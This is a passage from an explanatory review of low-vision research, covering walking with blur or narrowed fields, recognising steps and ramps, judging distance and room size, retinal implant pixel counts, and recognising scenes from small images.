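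People with low vision needed a much wider visual field than Pelli's volunteers did. Lovie-Kitchin and colleagues compared 109 people with low vision with 41 people of similar age and normal sight on an indoor obstacle course. Mobility began to suffer when the field was narrower than about 70 degrees. People became at risk of walking both slowly and unsafely between 31 and 52 degrees, depending on the type of field loss and whether they had had mobility training. The researchers called 15 degrees critical and recommended training people before their field became that narrow.

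Part of the difference is probably because, as Bailey points out, people with real field loss usually have other visual problems too. The studies also used different courses and definitions of failure. But if healthy volunteers could manage with a much smaller field than patients, they could perhaps also manage with more blur. The patient studies give no acuity limit to compare with Pelli's 2.0, so his figure is best treated as the acuity a person can get by with when their sight is otherwise normal.

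### Why walking tolerates blur

Walking mostly requires seeing large things. Bailey lists buildings, cars, poles and trees outdoors, and windows, doors, furniture and the lines where walls meet floors indoors. A lamp post 20 cm wide spans 100 minutes of arc from about 7 m away, so a person with an acuity of logMAR 2.0 could in principle see it at that distance. The same person would have to be within 1.7 m to see a pole 5 cm wide, which leaves about two seconds to avoid it at a slow walk of 0.8 m/s.

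Blur also leaves some of the most useful edges visible. Freedman, Achtemeier and colleagues (2019) tracked walkers' gaze indoors and found that people with low vision tended to look towards the boundary between the wall and the floor. That boundary may be a high-contrast guide to where the path goes.

Contrast matters so much partly because an obstacle can be much larger than the smallest detail a person can see and still blend into the background. Bailey notes that people with normal sight have a similar problem at dusk. Their peak contrast sensitivity falls to about 1.0, low enough to make walking harder, at the light level where navigators start to lose sight of the horizon.

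A narrow field causes a different problem, because the person may not be looking at the obstacle. Someone with a 10-degree field who is looking straight ahead can see a post 50 cm to one side only if it is nearly 6 m away or more. Any closer, they have to turn towards it to see it, and it moves further outside their field as they approach.

Movement also provides information that people can use when their vision is blurred. When people move, nearby things shift across their view faster than distant things, a cue called motion parallax. Jobling and colleagues measured how much this cue helps by showing 18 sighted people three upright plastic pipes about 60 cm away. Participants used one eye and said which pipe was out of line with the others, and whether it was nearer or farther. They kept their heads still in some trials and moved them from side to side in others.

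Six participants did the task with different amounts of blur. Moving their heads roughly halved the smallest depth difference they could detect, and this benefit was about the same with normal acuity as at logMAR 1.66. Blur made the task harder whether or not they moved. Moving also halved this threshold on average for ten people with low vision, whose average acuity was logMAR 1.04, and nine of them improved. Pelli had suggested that his volunteers might be using motion parallax in the maze, and these results make that plausible.

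### Walking with 625 points of light

Research on visual implants offers a more direct way to estimate how many pixels walking requires. Stimulating the visual part of the brain with an electrode can make a person see a spot of light, so an implant with many electrodes might produce a coarse picture of dots. In *Mobility Performance with a Pixelized Vision System*, Cha, Horch and Normann (1992) investigated how many dots a blind person would need to get around.

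The simulator consisted of a small video camera, a miniature monochrome monitor and a mask full of tiny holes, all mounted on goggles. The wearer used one eye and saw only the points of the screen behind the holes. Different masks gave between 100 and 1,024 dots, and lenses on the camera varied its field of view between 2 and 45.5 degrees. The picture never took up more than 1.7 degrees at the eye, so widening the camera's view made everything look smaller.

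The maze filled a room 8.4 m by 7 m. White cloth screens divided the room into squares 1.4 m wide, and a black paper cylinder 5 cm across and 1.8 m long hung beside each screen. Black stripes made the white walls easier to see, and arrows showed the way. The researchers changed the route and the positions of the obstacles for every trial so nobody could rely on memory. The average route was 24 m long and had 19 obstacles.

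Seven students with normal sight trained for three weeks, using 1,024 dots and a 13-degree field. They hardly moved on their first attempts, but their speed increased fivefold before levelling off after about 40 trials. They then walked the maze five times in each of 40 combinations of mask and lens. In conditions where they walked faster, they also bumped into fewer things. The correlation between the number of contacts and the logarithm of speed was about -0.96, so Cha and colleagues analysed speed alone.

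Without the simulator, the students walked at an average of 0.83 m/s. With it, they came close to that speed using a grid of 25 × 25 dots (625 in all) and a 30-degree field of view. Fewer dots slowed them down, and more made little difference. When the field was wider than 30 degrees, they slowed down again because objects looked too small. A device without the tiny display might not have that limit.

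Cha and colleagues summarised the results with an equation for walking speed in metres per second:

$$\text{speed}=0.166\log_{10}N+0.345\log_{10}V-0.278$$

Here *N* is the number of dots and *V* is the field of view in degrees. The equation has a standard error of 0.078 m/s and does not capture the slowing beyond 30 degrees. It gives these speeds for three grids:

| Grid | 10-degree field | 20-degree field | 30-degree field |
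|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.40 m/s | 0.50 m/s | 0.56 m/s |
| 25 × 25 | 0.53 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.70 m/s |
| 32 × 32 | 0.57 m/s | 0.67 m/s | 0.73 m/s |

The equation predicts a somewhat lower speed for the recommended grid than the nearly normal speed the students achieved. Doubling the number of dots adds about 0.05 m/s to walking speed, and doubling the width of the field adds about 0.10 m/s. With a fixed number of dots, a wider field means the dots show points farther apart in the scene, but the students still walked faster. This is strong evidence that they needed a wide field more than detail in this maze.

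Cha and colleagues give the effective acuity of the 25 × 25 grid with a 30-degree field as 20/600, or a MAR of 30 minutes of arc. But 25 dots across 30 degrees are 72 minutes apart. Head movements probably explain the difference, since they sweep the dots across the scene and reveal what lies between them. Cha and colleagues had earlier found that head movements improved acuity. A single still picture from the same grid would therefore contain less detail than 20/600 suggests.

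The spacing of 72 minutes of arc also fits the size of the obstacles. A 5 cm cylinder seen from 2.4 m away, or about three seconds' walk at the students' normal speed, looks as wide as the gap between two dots. With 10 × 10 dots across the same field, the spacing is 180 minutes of arc, and the equation still predicts about two-thirds of normal walking speed. This is reasonably consistent with Pelli's finding that people begin to have trouble at around 100 minutes of arc, though the decline looks gradual.

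However, the maze was easy to see in, with black obstacles against white walls under even lighting. When the same students took the 625-dot simulator outdoors for an informal test, those who knew the route walked at normal speed past trees, lamp posts and stairs, but those who didn't often had trouble working out where they were. Cha and colleagues concluded that 625 dots would be enough to avoid obstacles in familiar places that don't require much pattern recognition.

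### Streets and traffic

Avoiding collisions is a lenient test of mobility. The obstacles in a maze are close and stationary, an experimenter is usually watching, and most courses leave out steps and ramps. A person walking on a street also has to find the way and notice some hazards, including traffic, from much farther away.

In *Residual Gaze Behavior During Navigation in Blindness and Low Vision*, Feng, Garcia-Piña and colleagues (2025) had participants wear eye-tracking glasses while walking a half-mile route through Manhattan to a subway entrance and then back. They passed scaffolding, bike racks, food trucks and other pedestrians. The low-vision group had acuities of 20/400 or better, or a visual field narrower than 20 degrees. The blind group had poorer acuity or a field narrower than 10 degrees, but still had some sight.

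| Group | Participants | Average speed | Compared with sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully sighted | 12 | 1.50 m/s | 100% |
| Low vision | 10 | 1.23 m/s | 82% |
| Blind, with some sight | 4 | 1.14 m/s | 76% |
| Fully blind | 5 | 0.91 m/s | 61% |

The difference between the low-vision and blind groups was small enough to be due to chance. Even the blind group walked reliably faster than people with no sight, which suggests that very coarse vision is useful outdoors. But of the 19 participants with impaired sight, 15 used white canes, two had guide dogs, and almost all had received mobility training, so vision was not their only guide. People with no sight still walked at 61 per cent of sighted speed, so a fairly high walking speed does not prove that someone can see where they are going.

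Within the low-vision group, Feng and colleagues noticed a division at logMAR 1.0. People with that acuity or better walked faster than 1.2 m/s in 77 per cent of their trials, while those with poorer acuity walked slower than that in 70 per cent. This threshold is much stricter than Pelli's, and a busy street may well require more detail than a maze. But the evidence for a cutoff is weak, because the researchers found the division by inspecting the results of ten people, some of whom also had restricted visual fields. They also argue that walking slowly is partly deliberate, because it gives people more time to look around.

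The route had three turns at crossings, where participants could ask which way to go or whether the traffic light had changed. The experimenters would also stop anyone about to step into traffic. The speeds are therefore weak evidence of whether participants could have crossed safely on their own.

A rough calculation suggests that, for someone with low vision crossing a road, seeing a car is less difficult than telling that it is moving. Crossing a road 7 m wide at 1.2 m/s takes about six seconds, during which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 80 m. At that distance, a car 1.8 m wide spans 77 minutes of arc, enough for someone with an acuity of logMAR 1.5 to see it if it stands out from the background. It is harder to tell that the car is moving, because its image grows by only about a fifth in the next second and it may be one of several dull shapes along the road.

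In an experiment described in HealthDay's *Visually impaired adults can accurately judge arrival time of approaching vehicles*, people with macular degeneration estimated when a car would arrive about as accurately, on average, as people with normal vision when they could both see and hear it. Their estimates varied more from trial to trial, however. Macular degeneration also usually leaves peripheral vision intact, and estimating when a car will arrive is a different task from noticing it. For people with much poorer sight, *Head-Scanning Dynamics during Street-Crossing in Ultra-Low Vision* says it is still unclear how their vision affects the way they scan a street before crossing.

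Watching for nearby obstacles may also make it harder to notice other things. In Freedman and colleagues' study, sighted volunteers with blurred vision looked at the floor more often as they walked. They took longer to examine objects of interest and were still more likely to miss them, and people with real low vision missed even more. Walking speed does not measure these misses or the extra mental effort of walking with blurred vision.

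Some nearby hazards are also much thinner than the obstacles in a typical maze. A bare branch 1 cm thick at head height spans 17 minutes of arc from 2 m away, so seeing it in time requires an acuity of about logMAR 1.2, even against a bright sky. Someone with an acuity of logMAR 2.0, who could walk through Pelli's maze, would not see the branch until it was about 35 cm from their face.

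## Seeing steps, judging distance and keeping track of position

A step down can be harder to see than a much narrower branch. The ground is often the same colour on both sides of the step, so the edge may have almost no contrast. Researchers at the University of Minnesota have studied steps and ramps in a series of experiments, partly to help architects design buildings that people with low vision can use safely.

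### Five endings to a walkway

In *Visual accessibility of ramps and steps*, Legge, Yu and colleagues (2010) tested 48 sighted young adults on a walkway 1.2 m wide in a windowless classroom. Motorised jacks moved a panel at the far end into one of five positions: a step up, a step down, a ramp up, a ramp down or a flat continuation. The steps were 18 cm high, and the ramps rose or fell by the same amount over 2.4 m. The walkway and panel were painted the same grey, so participants had to rely on shape and shading.

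Participants sat on the walkway 5, 10 or 20 feet (1.5, 3.0 or 6.1 m) from the start of the panel, looked with one eye for up to four seconds, and said which of the five targets they saw. Guessing would give 20 per cent correct. Goggles reduced the acuity of half the participants to about 20/135 (mild blur) and of the other half to about 20/900 (severe blur). In each group, some participants saw the walkway against black walls and floor, which made its outline stand out, and the others saw it against grey.

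| Target | Mild blur, black surroundings | Mild blur, grey surroundings | Severe blur, black surroundings | Severe blur, grey surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step up | 100% | 99% | 83% | 78% |
| Step down | 95% | 81% | 64% | 31% |
| Ramp up | 73% | 79% | 73% | 51% |
| Ramp down | 83% | 73% | 49% | 48% |
| Flat | 89% | 76% | 60% | 49% |
| All targets | 88% | 81% | 66% | 51% |

Blur and low contrast reduced recognition of the step down the most. In the hardest condition, participants recognised it on 31 per cent of trials and called it flat on 27 per cent, the mistake most likely to cause a fall. Across all conditions, they called each ramp flat on about 23 per cent of trials. Overall accuracy was similar at 1.5 m (76 per cent) and 3 m (77 per cent), but dropped to 62 per cent at 6.1 m.

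Pelli's volunteers could walk through a maze until their acuity was poorer than logMAR 2.0. At logMAR 1.65, seated viewers missed a step down more than a third of the time, even when its outline had high contrast. Recognising a step from a distance therefore seems to take more detail than avoiding a post, and how much more depends heavily on contrast.

### Which cues survive blur

To explain the mistakes, Legge and colleagues listed the cues that distinguish the five targets. A step up has a vertical face, the riser, which is usually lighter or darker than the walkway, and it puts a kink in the walkway's side edges. A step down makes an L-shaped notch in the side edges, and a ramp bends them slightly. The far end of the panel also appears higher in the view if the panel goes up and lower if it goes down.

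The researchers used the pattern of mistakes to estimate how often participants noticed and used each cue:

| Cue | From 1.5 m | From 3 m | From 6.1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast at the riser, or kink (step up) | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| L-shaped notch (step down) | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Bend in the side edges (ramps) | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Height of the far end (all targets) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

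Their model assumes that participants notice each cue independently and then choose the likeliest target. Averaged over all distances, the riser and the kink each have a 0.70 probability of being noticed, so participants would miss both on 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, of trials. On 60 per cent of those trials, they would still notice that the far end is high and conclude that the target is a ramp up. The model therefore predicts that participants will mistake a step up for a ramp up on 5.4 per cent of trials, which matches the observed rate.

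That agreement is only limited evidence for the model, because the researchers estimated the probabilities from the same percentages. The flat target is a better test. Someone who notices no cues should answer "flat", so the model predicts that people will always get the flat target right. They got it right only 69 per cent of the time, and most of their errors were mistaking it for a ramp, so they must sometimes have misjudged the height of the far end.

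Even so, height is the cue that depends least on distance, and geometry suggests why it should also remain usable despite blur. For a seated viewer whose eyes are 1.13 m above the walkway, raising the far end by 18 cm shifts it by about 110 minutes of arc from 3 m away and about 70 from 6.1 m. Both shifts are larger than the 45 minutes that a person can resolve at logMAR 1.65. But the participants saw the same panel in the same room dozens of times and could learn where its far end should be, which a pedestrian in an unfamiliar building usually can't do.

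The bends at the ramps were hard to notice at any distance, and hardest from 1.5 m, although they were largest there. The researchers suspect that participants looked straight ahead and not far enough down. In the group with mild blur and black surroundings, accuracy was higher from 3 m (93 per cent) than from 1.5 m (82 per cent).

The notch at a step down is the only cue that distinguishes the step from a ramp down. Legge and colleagues calculated that the notch spans about 50 minutes of arc from 4 m away. They assumed that it must be as big as the smallest letter a person can read, and estimated that someone with 20/200 acuity might see it from 4 m, but someone with 20/500 acuity only when about to step over the edge. This assumption looks too strict, since volunteers with 20/900 acuity recognised the step down on 64 per cent of trials against a black background. If the notch only has to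 be as large as the minimum angle of resolution, an acuity of 20/1000 is enough at 4 m, which fits the results much better.

Contrast at the riser depends on where the light comes from. With a window beyond the step, the riser was in shadow and the lighter surface was about six times as bright as the darker one. The ratio was about 2 under overhead lights and only 1.5 with a window on the viewer's side. The window beyond the step made the step up easier to recognise against grey surroundings, but changed overall accuracy by only about four percentage points. The researchers also blurred photographs of an outdoor staircase. Its sunlit risers remained visible from below as bright bands even with severe blur, but the stairs disappeared when viewed from above.

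Texture normally helps people see how a surface slopes, so one might expect a patterned floor to make steps and ramps easier to see. Because blur hides fine textures such as carpet weave or gravel, Bochsler, Legge and colleagues (2012), in *Seeing Steps and Ramps with Simulated Low Acuity*, covered the walkway with a checkerboard of black and white squares 30 cm wide. From 3 m away, each square spans more than 5 degrees, easily large enough to see at 20/900.

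With severe blur, the checkerboard lowered recognition accuracy to 47 per cent, from 58 per cent on the plain grey walkway, though the harm was clear only against black surroundings. With mild blur, the pattern made no reliable difference. The checkerboard probably did harm because its squares were visible and added many edges unrelated to the step. A riser no longer stands out when dark and light bands cross the whole walkway, and the corners of the squares hide the notch. Bochsler and colleagues suggest that a checkerboard may be the worst case and that stripes running along the walkway might help by repeating the kink or bend in its side edges, but they did not test this.

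### People with low vision and the benefit of walking

In *Recognition of Ramps and Steps by People with Low Vision* (2013), Bochsler, Legge and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 16 people whose acuities ranged from about 20/200 to 20/3000. Most recognised more targets than expected for goggle wearers with the same acuity. One of the two clear exceptions was the person with 20/3000, whose acuity was far outside the range the goggles covered.

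The step up was again the easiest target and the ramp down the hardest. But people with low vision mistook the step down for flat ground on only 2.4 per cent of trials, compared with 13.2 per cent for the goggle wearers. Neither the contrast of the surroundings nor the direction of the light reliably affected how well people with low vision did, though an experiment with 16 people could easily have missed a small effect.

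Better contrast sensitivity does not seem to explain their advantage. Thirteen of the 16 could read at least one letter on the contrast chart, and their average score was 0.58, about the same as through the stronger goggles. Years of practice are a more plausible explanation, but the researchers could not rule out a problem with the goggles. The goggles scatter room light into the wearer's eye, though a tube on the front blocked most of it in the original experiment. In a check without the tube, accuracy from 3 m fell from 77 to 64 per cent. Any remaining glare would have worsened the volunteers' results for reasons that have little to do with acuity.

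In another experiment, 13 of the participants with low vision either stood 3 m from the target or started 6.1 m away and walked to the same spot before answering. Walking raised their accuracy from 68 to 81 per cent, and from 66 to 85 per cent for the step down. In the checkerboard study, 18 sighted volunteers with severe blur did a similar test, and their accuracy rose from 52 to 74 per cent. The starting figures of 68 and 52 per cent are not directly comparable, because half of the sighted volunteers' trials used the checkerboard.

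Walkers never got closer to the target than people who stood still, so they did not benefit from a larger final image. They had more time, about 8 seconds per trial rather than 4. But people in the standing trials could take as long as they liked and usually answered quickly, so Bochsler and colleagues doubt that the extra time explains the walkers' advantage.

They suggest three ways in which movement could help. One is motion parallax, the cue that Jobling and colleagues tested with plastic pipes. Another is that more of the lower surface comes into view as a person approaches a step down. The third is that coarse, faint patterns are easier to see when they move across the eye. The experiments do not separate these explanations. *Critical Viewing Distance for Object Recognition under Degraded Vision* found that moving views also helped people recognise objects.

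These participants knew exactly where to look and that one of five targets was in front of them. A pedestrian who isn't expecting a step would probably miss it more often.

*The effect of illumination on the visibility of steps and ramps* (Lei, Gage and colleagues, 2024) reports tests at 800, 80 and 8 lux, a range from bright office lighting to a very dim room. Recognition accuracy did not change with light level, either for people with low vision or for sighted volunteers with blur, but people with low vision became less confident as the light dimmed. Contrast sensitivity best predicted how well they recognised the targets, while acuity best predicted how confident they felt. Surveys such as Wu's, which ask people what they can see, may therefore overstate the importance of acuity for tasks like this one.

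### Judging distance from the horizon

People need to recognise a hazard and know how far away it is. Blur removes several of the usual distance cues, including fine texture and the details that make familiar objects recognisable. Yet Tarampi (2010, *Complex spatial updating in simulated low vision*) found that people can judge distances well when they can barely see the target.

In earlier tests that Tarampi describes, sighted people wore goggles through which an orange traffic cone 2 to 3.5 m away looked like only a faint blob. They then put on a blindfold and walked to where they thought the cone was. On average, they walked almost exactly the right distance, though individuals varied somewhat more than they did with clear vision. The result was the same in another room with targets up to 6 m away.

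But a person could do this by deciding in advance how many steps to take. In the main experiments, participants therefore set off blindfolded in one direction, then turned on a signal and walked to the target, so they had to keep track of its position as they moved. Blur again made no difference to the distances they walked. Creem-Regehr and colleagues give the average acuity in the published version of this work as logMAR 1.53, with a contrast sensitivity of 0.36.

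A likely explanation is that people use the angle between the target and the horizon. For a person standing on level ground, the distance *d* to a point on the ground is

$$d=h\cot\theta$$

where *h* is the height of the person's eyes and θ is the angle of the target below the horizon. If the eyes are 1.6 m above the ground and the target is 21.8 degrees below the horizon, the distance is 1.6 × 2.5, or 4 m.

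This method tolerates blur because it requires only the target's direction, not any detail in the target. Judging its angle below the horizon 1 degree too small, an error larger than the smallest detail visible at logMAR 1.65, changes the estimate from 4 m to 4.2 m. The same error makes a target 10 m away, which is only 9.1 degrees below the horizon, seem 11.3 m away. The good results at up to 6 m therefore do not show that people with blurred vision can judge distances across a street.

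Indoors, where people cannot see the horizon, they appear to use the line where the floor meets the far wall instead. In an experiment that Creem-Regehr and colleagues describe, Kristina Rand and others hung material that matched the floor along the bottom of a classroom wall. Volunteers with an acuity of logMAR 1.60 could not see where the floor ended, so the boundary seemed higher than it was. This increased the apparent angle between the boundary and targets on the floor, and the volunteers judged the targets to be closer. For example, if the material raised the perceived horizon by 2 degrees, the formula would put a target 4 m away at about 3.6 m.

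The same thing could happen in real buildings. Creem-Regehr and colleagues show a photograph of a hotel conference room where the black carpet continues up the wall. With simulated low vision, the boundary between the floor and the wall disappears.

The formula also assumes that the target is on the ground. Rand and others tested what happens when it isn't by placing objects on stands, some black and some the same grey as the floor. With normal vision, people could see both kinds of stand and judged the objects' distance and size accurately. With an acuity of logMAR 1.51, they could still see the black stands but not the grey ones. When they couldn't see the stand, they judged the object to be larger and farther away than it was, as if it were resting on the floor behind its true position.

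The size of this error follows from similar triangles. If the base of an object is at height *s* and the viewer assumes it is on the floor, its apparent distance is

$$d'=d\,\frac{h}{h-s}$$

To a person whose eyes are 1.6 m above the ground, an object 2.7 m away on an invisible stand 30 cm high would seem to be 3.3 m away. Someone walking towards it would reach it 60 cm sooner than expected. A sign on a thin pole or a table with glass legs could cause the same problem, even for someone who can see the sign or tabletop clearly enough to identify it.

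### Room size and position

The boundary between floor and wall also helps people judge how big a room is. Legge, Gage and colleagues tested 32 sighted students in seven rectangular spaces, including small offices, classrooms and a hallway (*Indoor Spatial Updating with Reduced Visual Information*, 2016). An experimenter led each student from the door along three straight segments, each about 1 to 3 m long. Without looking back, the student then estimated the room's length and width, and the distance and direction to the door.

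Severe blur (20/900) made judgements of room size much worse, while mild blur (20/135) had no effect. For a 6.1 m wall on the side of the room with the door, the average error was 1.5 m with clear vision and 2.8 m with severe blur. For the room's other dimension, the error rose from 1.0 m to 1.9 m. The researchers think severe blur hid the boundary between floor and wall in some rooms. Narrowing the visual field to 8 degrees also increased some errors, but usually by less.

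Blur had little effect on keeping track of position. The students' estimates of the distance back to the door were off by about 1 m whether their vision was clear or blurred. Only severe blur affected their estimates of direction, increasing the average error from 26.5 to 39.9 degrees. The error was large even with clear vision, when students were allowed to look back at the door, partly because they had to put the angle into words.

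People can keep track of their position without seeing at all, so this result does not show that coarse vision is enough for the task. Students who looked at the room for ten seconds and then walked the path blindfolded did just as well. In a second experiment, the researchers pushed 16 other students along the paths in a wheelchair, and these students made errors no larger than the walkers'. The inner ear, which senses turns and changes in speed, probably supplied much of the information. A camera has no such sense, so a device that relied only on a blurred image might perform much worse.

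A companion study, *Indoor spatial updating with impaired vision* (Legge, Granquist and colleagues, 2016), tested 32 sighted people, 16 people with low vision and 16 blind people. According to Creem-Regehr and colleagues, all three groups kept track of their position equally well. People with low vision also judged room size as accurately as sighted people, while the blind group did little better than chance. The goggles may have made the volunteers' vision worse than that of the people with low vision, or the people with low vision may have learned other ways to judge a room. Either way, goggle experiments again seem to exaggerate how much people with long experience of poor acuity struggle.

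Longer routes are harder because small errors in position add up and a person needs landmarks to correct them. Creem-Regehr and colleagues describe experiments in which sighted volunteers walked through a large building with their acuity reduced to logMAR 1.44 and later pointed towards places they had passed. They remembered the locations less accurately than after walking with clear vision. They also overestimated how far and how fast they had walked.

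But some of the memory loss apparently occurred because watching for hazards took up attention that the volunteers needed for learning the route. When an experimenter guided them through the building, they remembered the locations better, even though their vision was just as blurred. They also responded faster to sounds and felt less anxious. Older volunteers benefited even more from having a guide.

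### Predicting which hazards people will see

Architects could find badly placed steps before construction if software could predict what people with low vision would see. *Validating a model of architectural hazard visibility with low-vision observers* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested a program designed to make such predictions.

The program starts with a three-dimensional design of a building, including its lights, and calculates an image of the view from a chosen position. It then applies Thompson and colleagues' filter, set to a particular person's acuity and contrast sensitivity. It finds the remaining boundaries between light and dark and compares them with the true edges of surfaces in the design. Each point on a true edge gets a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for points closer to a visible boundary. A step's hazard visibility score is the average of the scores across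 it.

To test the score, Liu and colleagues showed people 250 computer-generated images of the Minnesota walkway from 3 m away. The walkway had a step up or down of 18 cm or 2.5 cm, or continued flat, and the lighting and viewing direction varied. People with clear vision were right 98 per cent of the time. The researchers then tested seven sighted people at logMAR 1.2, seven at logMAR 1.62, and ten people with low vision whose acuities ranged from 0.8 to 1.66.

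They fitted the same kind of curve that Wu used for yes/no answers, with the visibility score in place of a person's ability. Its slope, which corresponds to Wu's discriminability, was 3.02 for moderate blur, 1.54 for severe blur and 3.45 for low vision. Raising the score from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 6 with moderate blur, 2.5 with severe blur and 8 with low vision. The relationship was positive and reliable for all ten people with low vision and for 12 of the 14 goggle wearers.

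The score is useful, but it leaves much of people's performance unexplained. Among people with low vision, it accounted for 4 to 42 per cent of the variation in an individual's answers, and it was a better predictor for those with milder vision loss. In the severe-blur group, accuracy levelled off at about 50 per cent even for steps with high scores. Many of these were large steps up that participants mistook for small steps up or large steps down. Participants may have seen the edges without being able to tell what shape they belonged to, a kind of failure the program does not model.

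The program also treats every part of an edge as equally important. In one image of a small step down, the two corners scored 0.89, while the long horizontal edge between them scored 0.05. The whole step scored 0.11, which would mark it as almost invisible. But a person who notices one corner may recognise the step without seeing the rest.

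## Recognising objects and scenes from few pixels

Recognising something takes more than seeing its edges. Researchers have studied how much detail people need for this by showing them very small digital pictures. They report their results in pixels, so we need to convert between pixels and acuity to compare these results with the acuities in earlier sections.

### From acuity to pixels

Someone with 20/20 vision can resolve about 30 cycles per degree. An image needs at least two pixels per cycle, one for each stripe, so matching 20/20 vision takes about 60 pixels per degree. Poorer acuity needs fewer pixels, in proportion to the MAR. For a view *W* degrees wide, the number of pixels across is

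$$N\approx\frac{60\,W}{\text{MAR}}$$

Each pixel then covers an angle equal to the MAR.

| logMAR | MAR (minutes of arc) | Pixels across a 30-degree view | Pixels across a 60-degree view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 180 | 360 |
| 1.65 | 45 | 40 | 81 |
| 2.0 | 100 | 18 | 36 |

The number of pixels falls with the square of the MAR. A square 60-degree view takes about 130,000 pixels at logMAR 1.0 and about 1,300 at logMAR 2.0.

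Retinal implants allow a direct test of this formula, because engineers know exactly how many pixels they contain. PRIMA is a chip 2 mm wide that surgeons place under the retina of people with advanced macular degeneration. It has 378 pixels, each 100 micrometres wide. In *Simulation of prosthetic vision with the PRIMA system*, Kochnev Goldstein, Park and colleagues (2026) calculate that a pixel matching 20/20 vision would be only 4.8 micrometres wide on the retina. PRIMA's pixels are about 21 times as wide, so the predicted acuity is 20/417, or logMAR 1.32. In *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*, Holz, Le Mer and colleagues (2025) report that patients' acuity a year after surgery, measured without zoom or image processing, averaged logMAR 1.32, the same as the prediction.

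An older implant, Alpha-IMS, had 1,500 pixels covering 10 by 10 degrees, which should allow an acuity of about logMAR 1.2. *Artificial vision with wirelessly powered subretinal electronic implant alpha-IMS* (Stingl, Bartz-Schmidt and colleagues, 2013) reports that only two of eight patients could complete a standard acuity test, and they scored 1.43 and 2.0, both worse than predicted. The formula is therefore best treated as giving the minimum number of pixels for a given acuity. An image with fewer pixels will usually contain less detail than a person with that acuity can see, but an image with enough pixels may still be worse in other ways.

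### Where the conversion is inexact

One reason to allow some extra pixels is that details may not line up with the pixel grid. If each stripe in a pattern is one pixel wide but falls half on one pixel and half on the next, every pixel records an equal mix of dark and light, and the pattern turns a uniform grey. *Electronic photoreceptors enable prosthetic visual acuity matching the natural resolution in rats* describes an earlier PRIMA trial in which the smallest detail patients could see was 1.17 pixels wide on average. *Maximizing the fidelity of a photovoltaic subretinal prosthesis for human patients* (Jensen, Ly and colleagues, 2026) evaluates designs for future implants using a gap 1.2 pixels wide. About a fifth more pixels in each direction seems a sensible margin.

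Other factors could reduce the number of pixels needed. Kochnev Goldstein and colleagues cite evidence that eye movements can improve resolution by up to 30 per cent, much as head movements helped the students who walked through a maze with a grid of dots. For their filter, Thompson and colleagues put the limit of normal letter recognition at 14 cycles per degree, which would take only 28 pixels per degree. The formula also leaves out contrast sensitivity, and a camera with few pixels can still record faint differences in lightness that many people with low vision cannot see.

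An ordinary lens, which keeps straight lines straight, also gives each degree at the edge of the picture more pixels than each degree at the centre. In a 60-degree view, the centre gets about 9 per cent fewer pixels per degree than the average, so matching logMAR 1.0 there takes 397 pixels across rather than 360. In a 120-degree view, it takes about 1,190 rather than 720. The eye, by contrast, sees the finest detail at the centre of its view, so a camera that matches a person's acuity everywhere records more detail at the edges than the person sees in a single glance.

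How a picture is displayed also affects how easily people recognise it. In 1973, Leon Harmon and Bela Julesz published a portrait of Abraham Lincoln made of large grey squares. Blurring the portrait made it easier to recognise, although blurring cannot add information about Lincoln. Goffaux (2016), in *Book Review*, explains that the edges of the squares are sharp details that the original image did not contain. A picture eight squares wide can show about four light-dark cycles of real detail across its width, and the false edges add finer patterns starting just above that limit.

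Harmon and Julesz thought that these finer patterns masked the coarse ones next to them. Morrone, Burr and Ross (1983), in *Added noise restores recognizability of coarse quantized images*, challenged this by adding more fine detail in the form of random noise. Recognition improved, although the false edges were as strong as before. They suggested that noise stops the visual system from organising the picture into blocks, so the viewer can see the face. Morrone (1997), in *Capture and transparency in coarse quantized images*, reports that blocks make letters and faces much harder to recognise than an equivalent amount of blur. Experiments that use square pixels therefore tend to overestimate how many pixels recognition takes.

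### Naming a scene from a thumbnail

In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman avoided this problem by reducing photographs to between 8 × 8 and 64 × 64 pixels and then enlarging them with smoothing, so that no squares were visible. Six people sorted 585 colour pictures into 15 categories, including bedroom, kitchen, coast, forest and street. At 32 × 32 pixels, they chose the right category more than 80 per cent of the time, only 7 per cent below their result at 256 × 256. Accuracy dropped quickly at smaller sizes.

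Six other people did the same test in shades of grey and needed about 64 × 64 pixels. Each colour pixel consists of three numbers, so a 32 × 32 colour picture contains 3,072 numbers and a 64 × 64 grey one contains 4,096. Colour thus made up for halving the number of pixels in each direction, without increasing the amount of data.

*How many pixels make an image?* (Torralba, 2009) again concluded that 32 × 32 colour pixels are enough to identify the type of scene. A blog post about the paper, *how many pixels make an object like 30* (2011), reports that people often did better than chance even at 4 × 4 pixels, the lowest resolution tested. At 16 × 16, they identified 75 per cent of outdoor scenes. Indoor scenes took more pixels, partly because colour is less informative indoors. A green picture is probably a forest and a blue and beige one a beach, but a beige room could be almost any room.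 Outdoor scenes also tend to contain fewer surfaces.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Subjective Affective Responses to Natural Scenes Require Understanding, Not Spatial Frequency Bands*, people viewed pictures containing only a narrow range of detail. They identified pictures better from detail at around 13.5 cycles per image, which takes at least 27 pixels across, than from detail at around 4 cycles, which takes 8. They did worst with only the finest detail, at around 512 cycles. These results broadly support Torralba's figure, although the pictures and the task were different.

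To put these results on the acuity scale, we have to guess how wide a view the photographs show. If the view is about 50 degrees wide, an image 32 pixels across corresponds to logMAR 1.97 and one 16 pixels across to logMAR 2.27. People can therefore recognise a type of place at about the acuity where Pelli's volunteers began to have trouble walking through a maze.

Real places may be harder to recognise than this suggests. The participants chose from a list of categories, and a photographer had usually pointed the camera at something typical of the place. Larson and Loschky (2009) point out that a real scene fills the whole visual field, whereas a picture on a screen usually fills much less of it. A viewer can take in a thumbnail at a glance, but someone with a narrow visual field would have to look around a real room and piece together its layout.

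### Why the scene survives when its objects do not

A scene's category depends largely on features that fill much of the picture. A street has tall surfaces on both sides, a flat one between them and a patch of sky above. A beach consists of a few horizontal bands. These layouts and their colours remain visible in an image of a few hundred pixels, and people can recognise a scene from them without recognising any single object in it.

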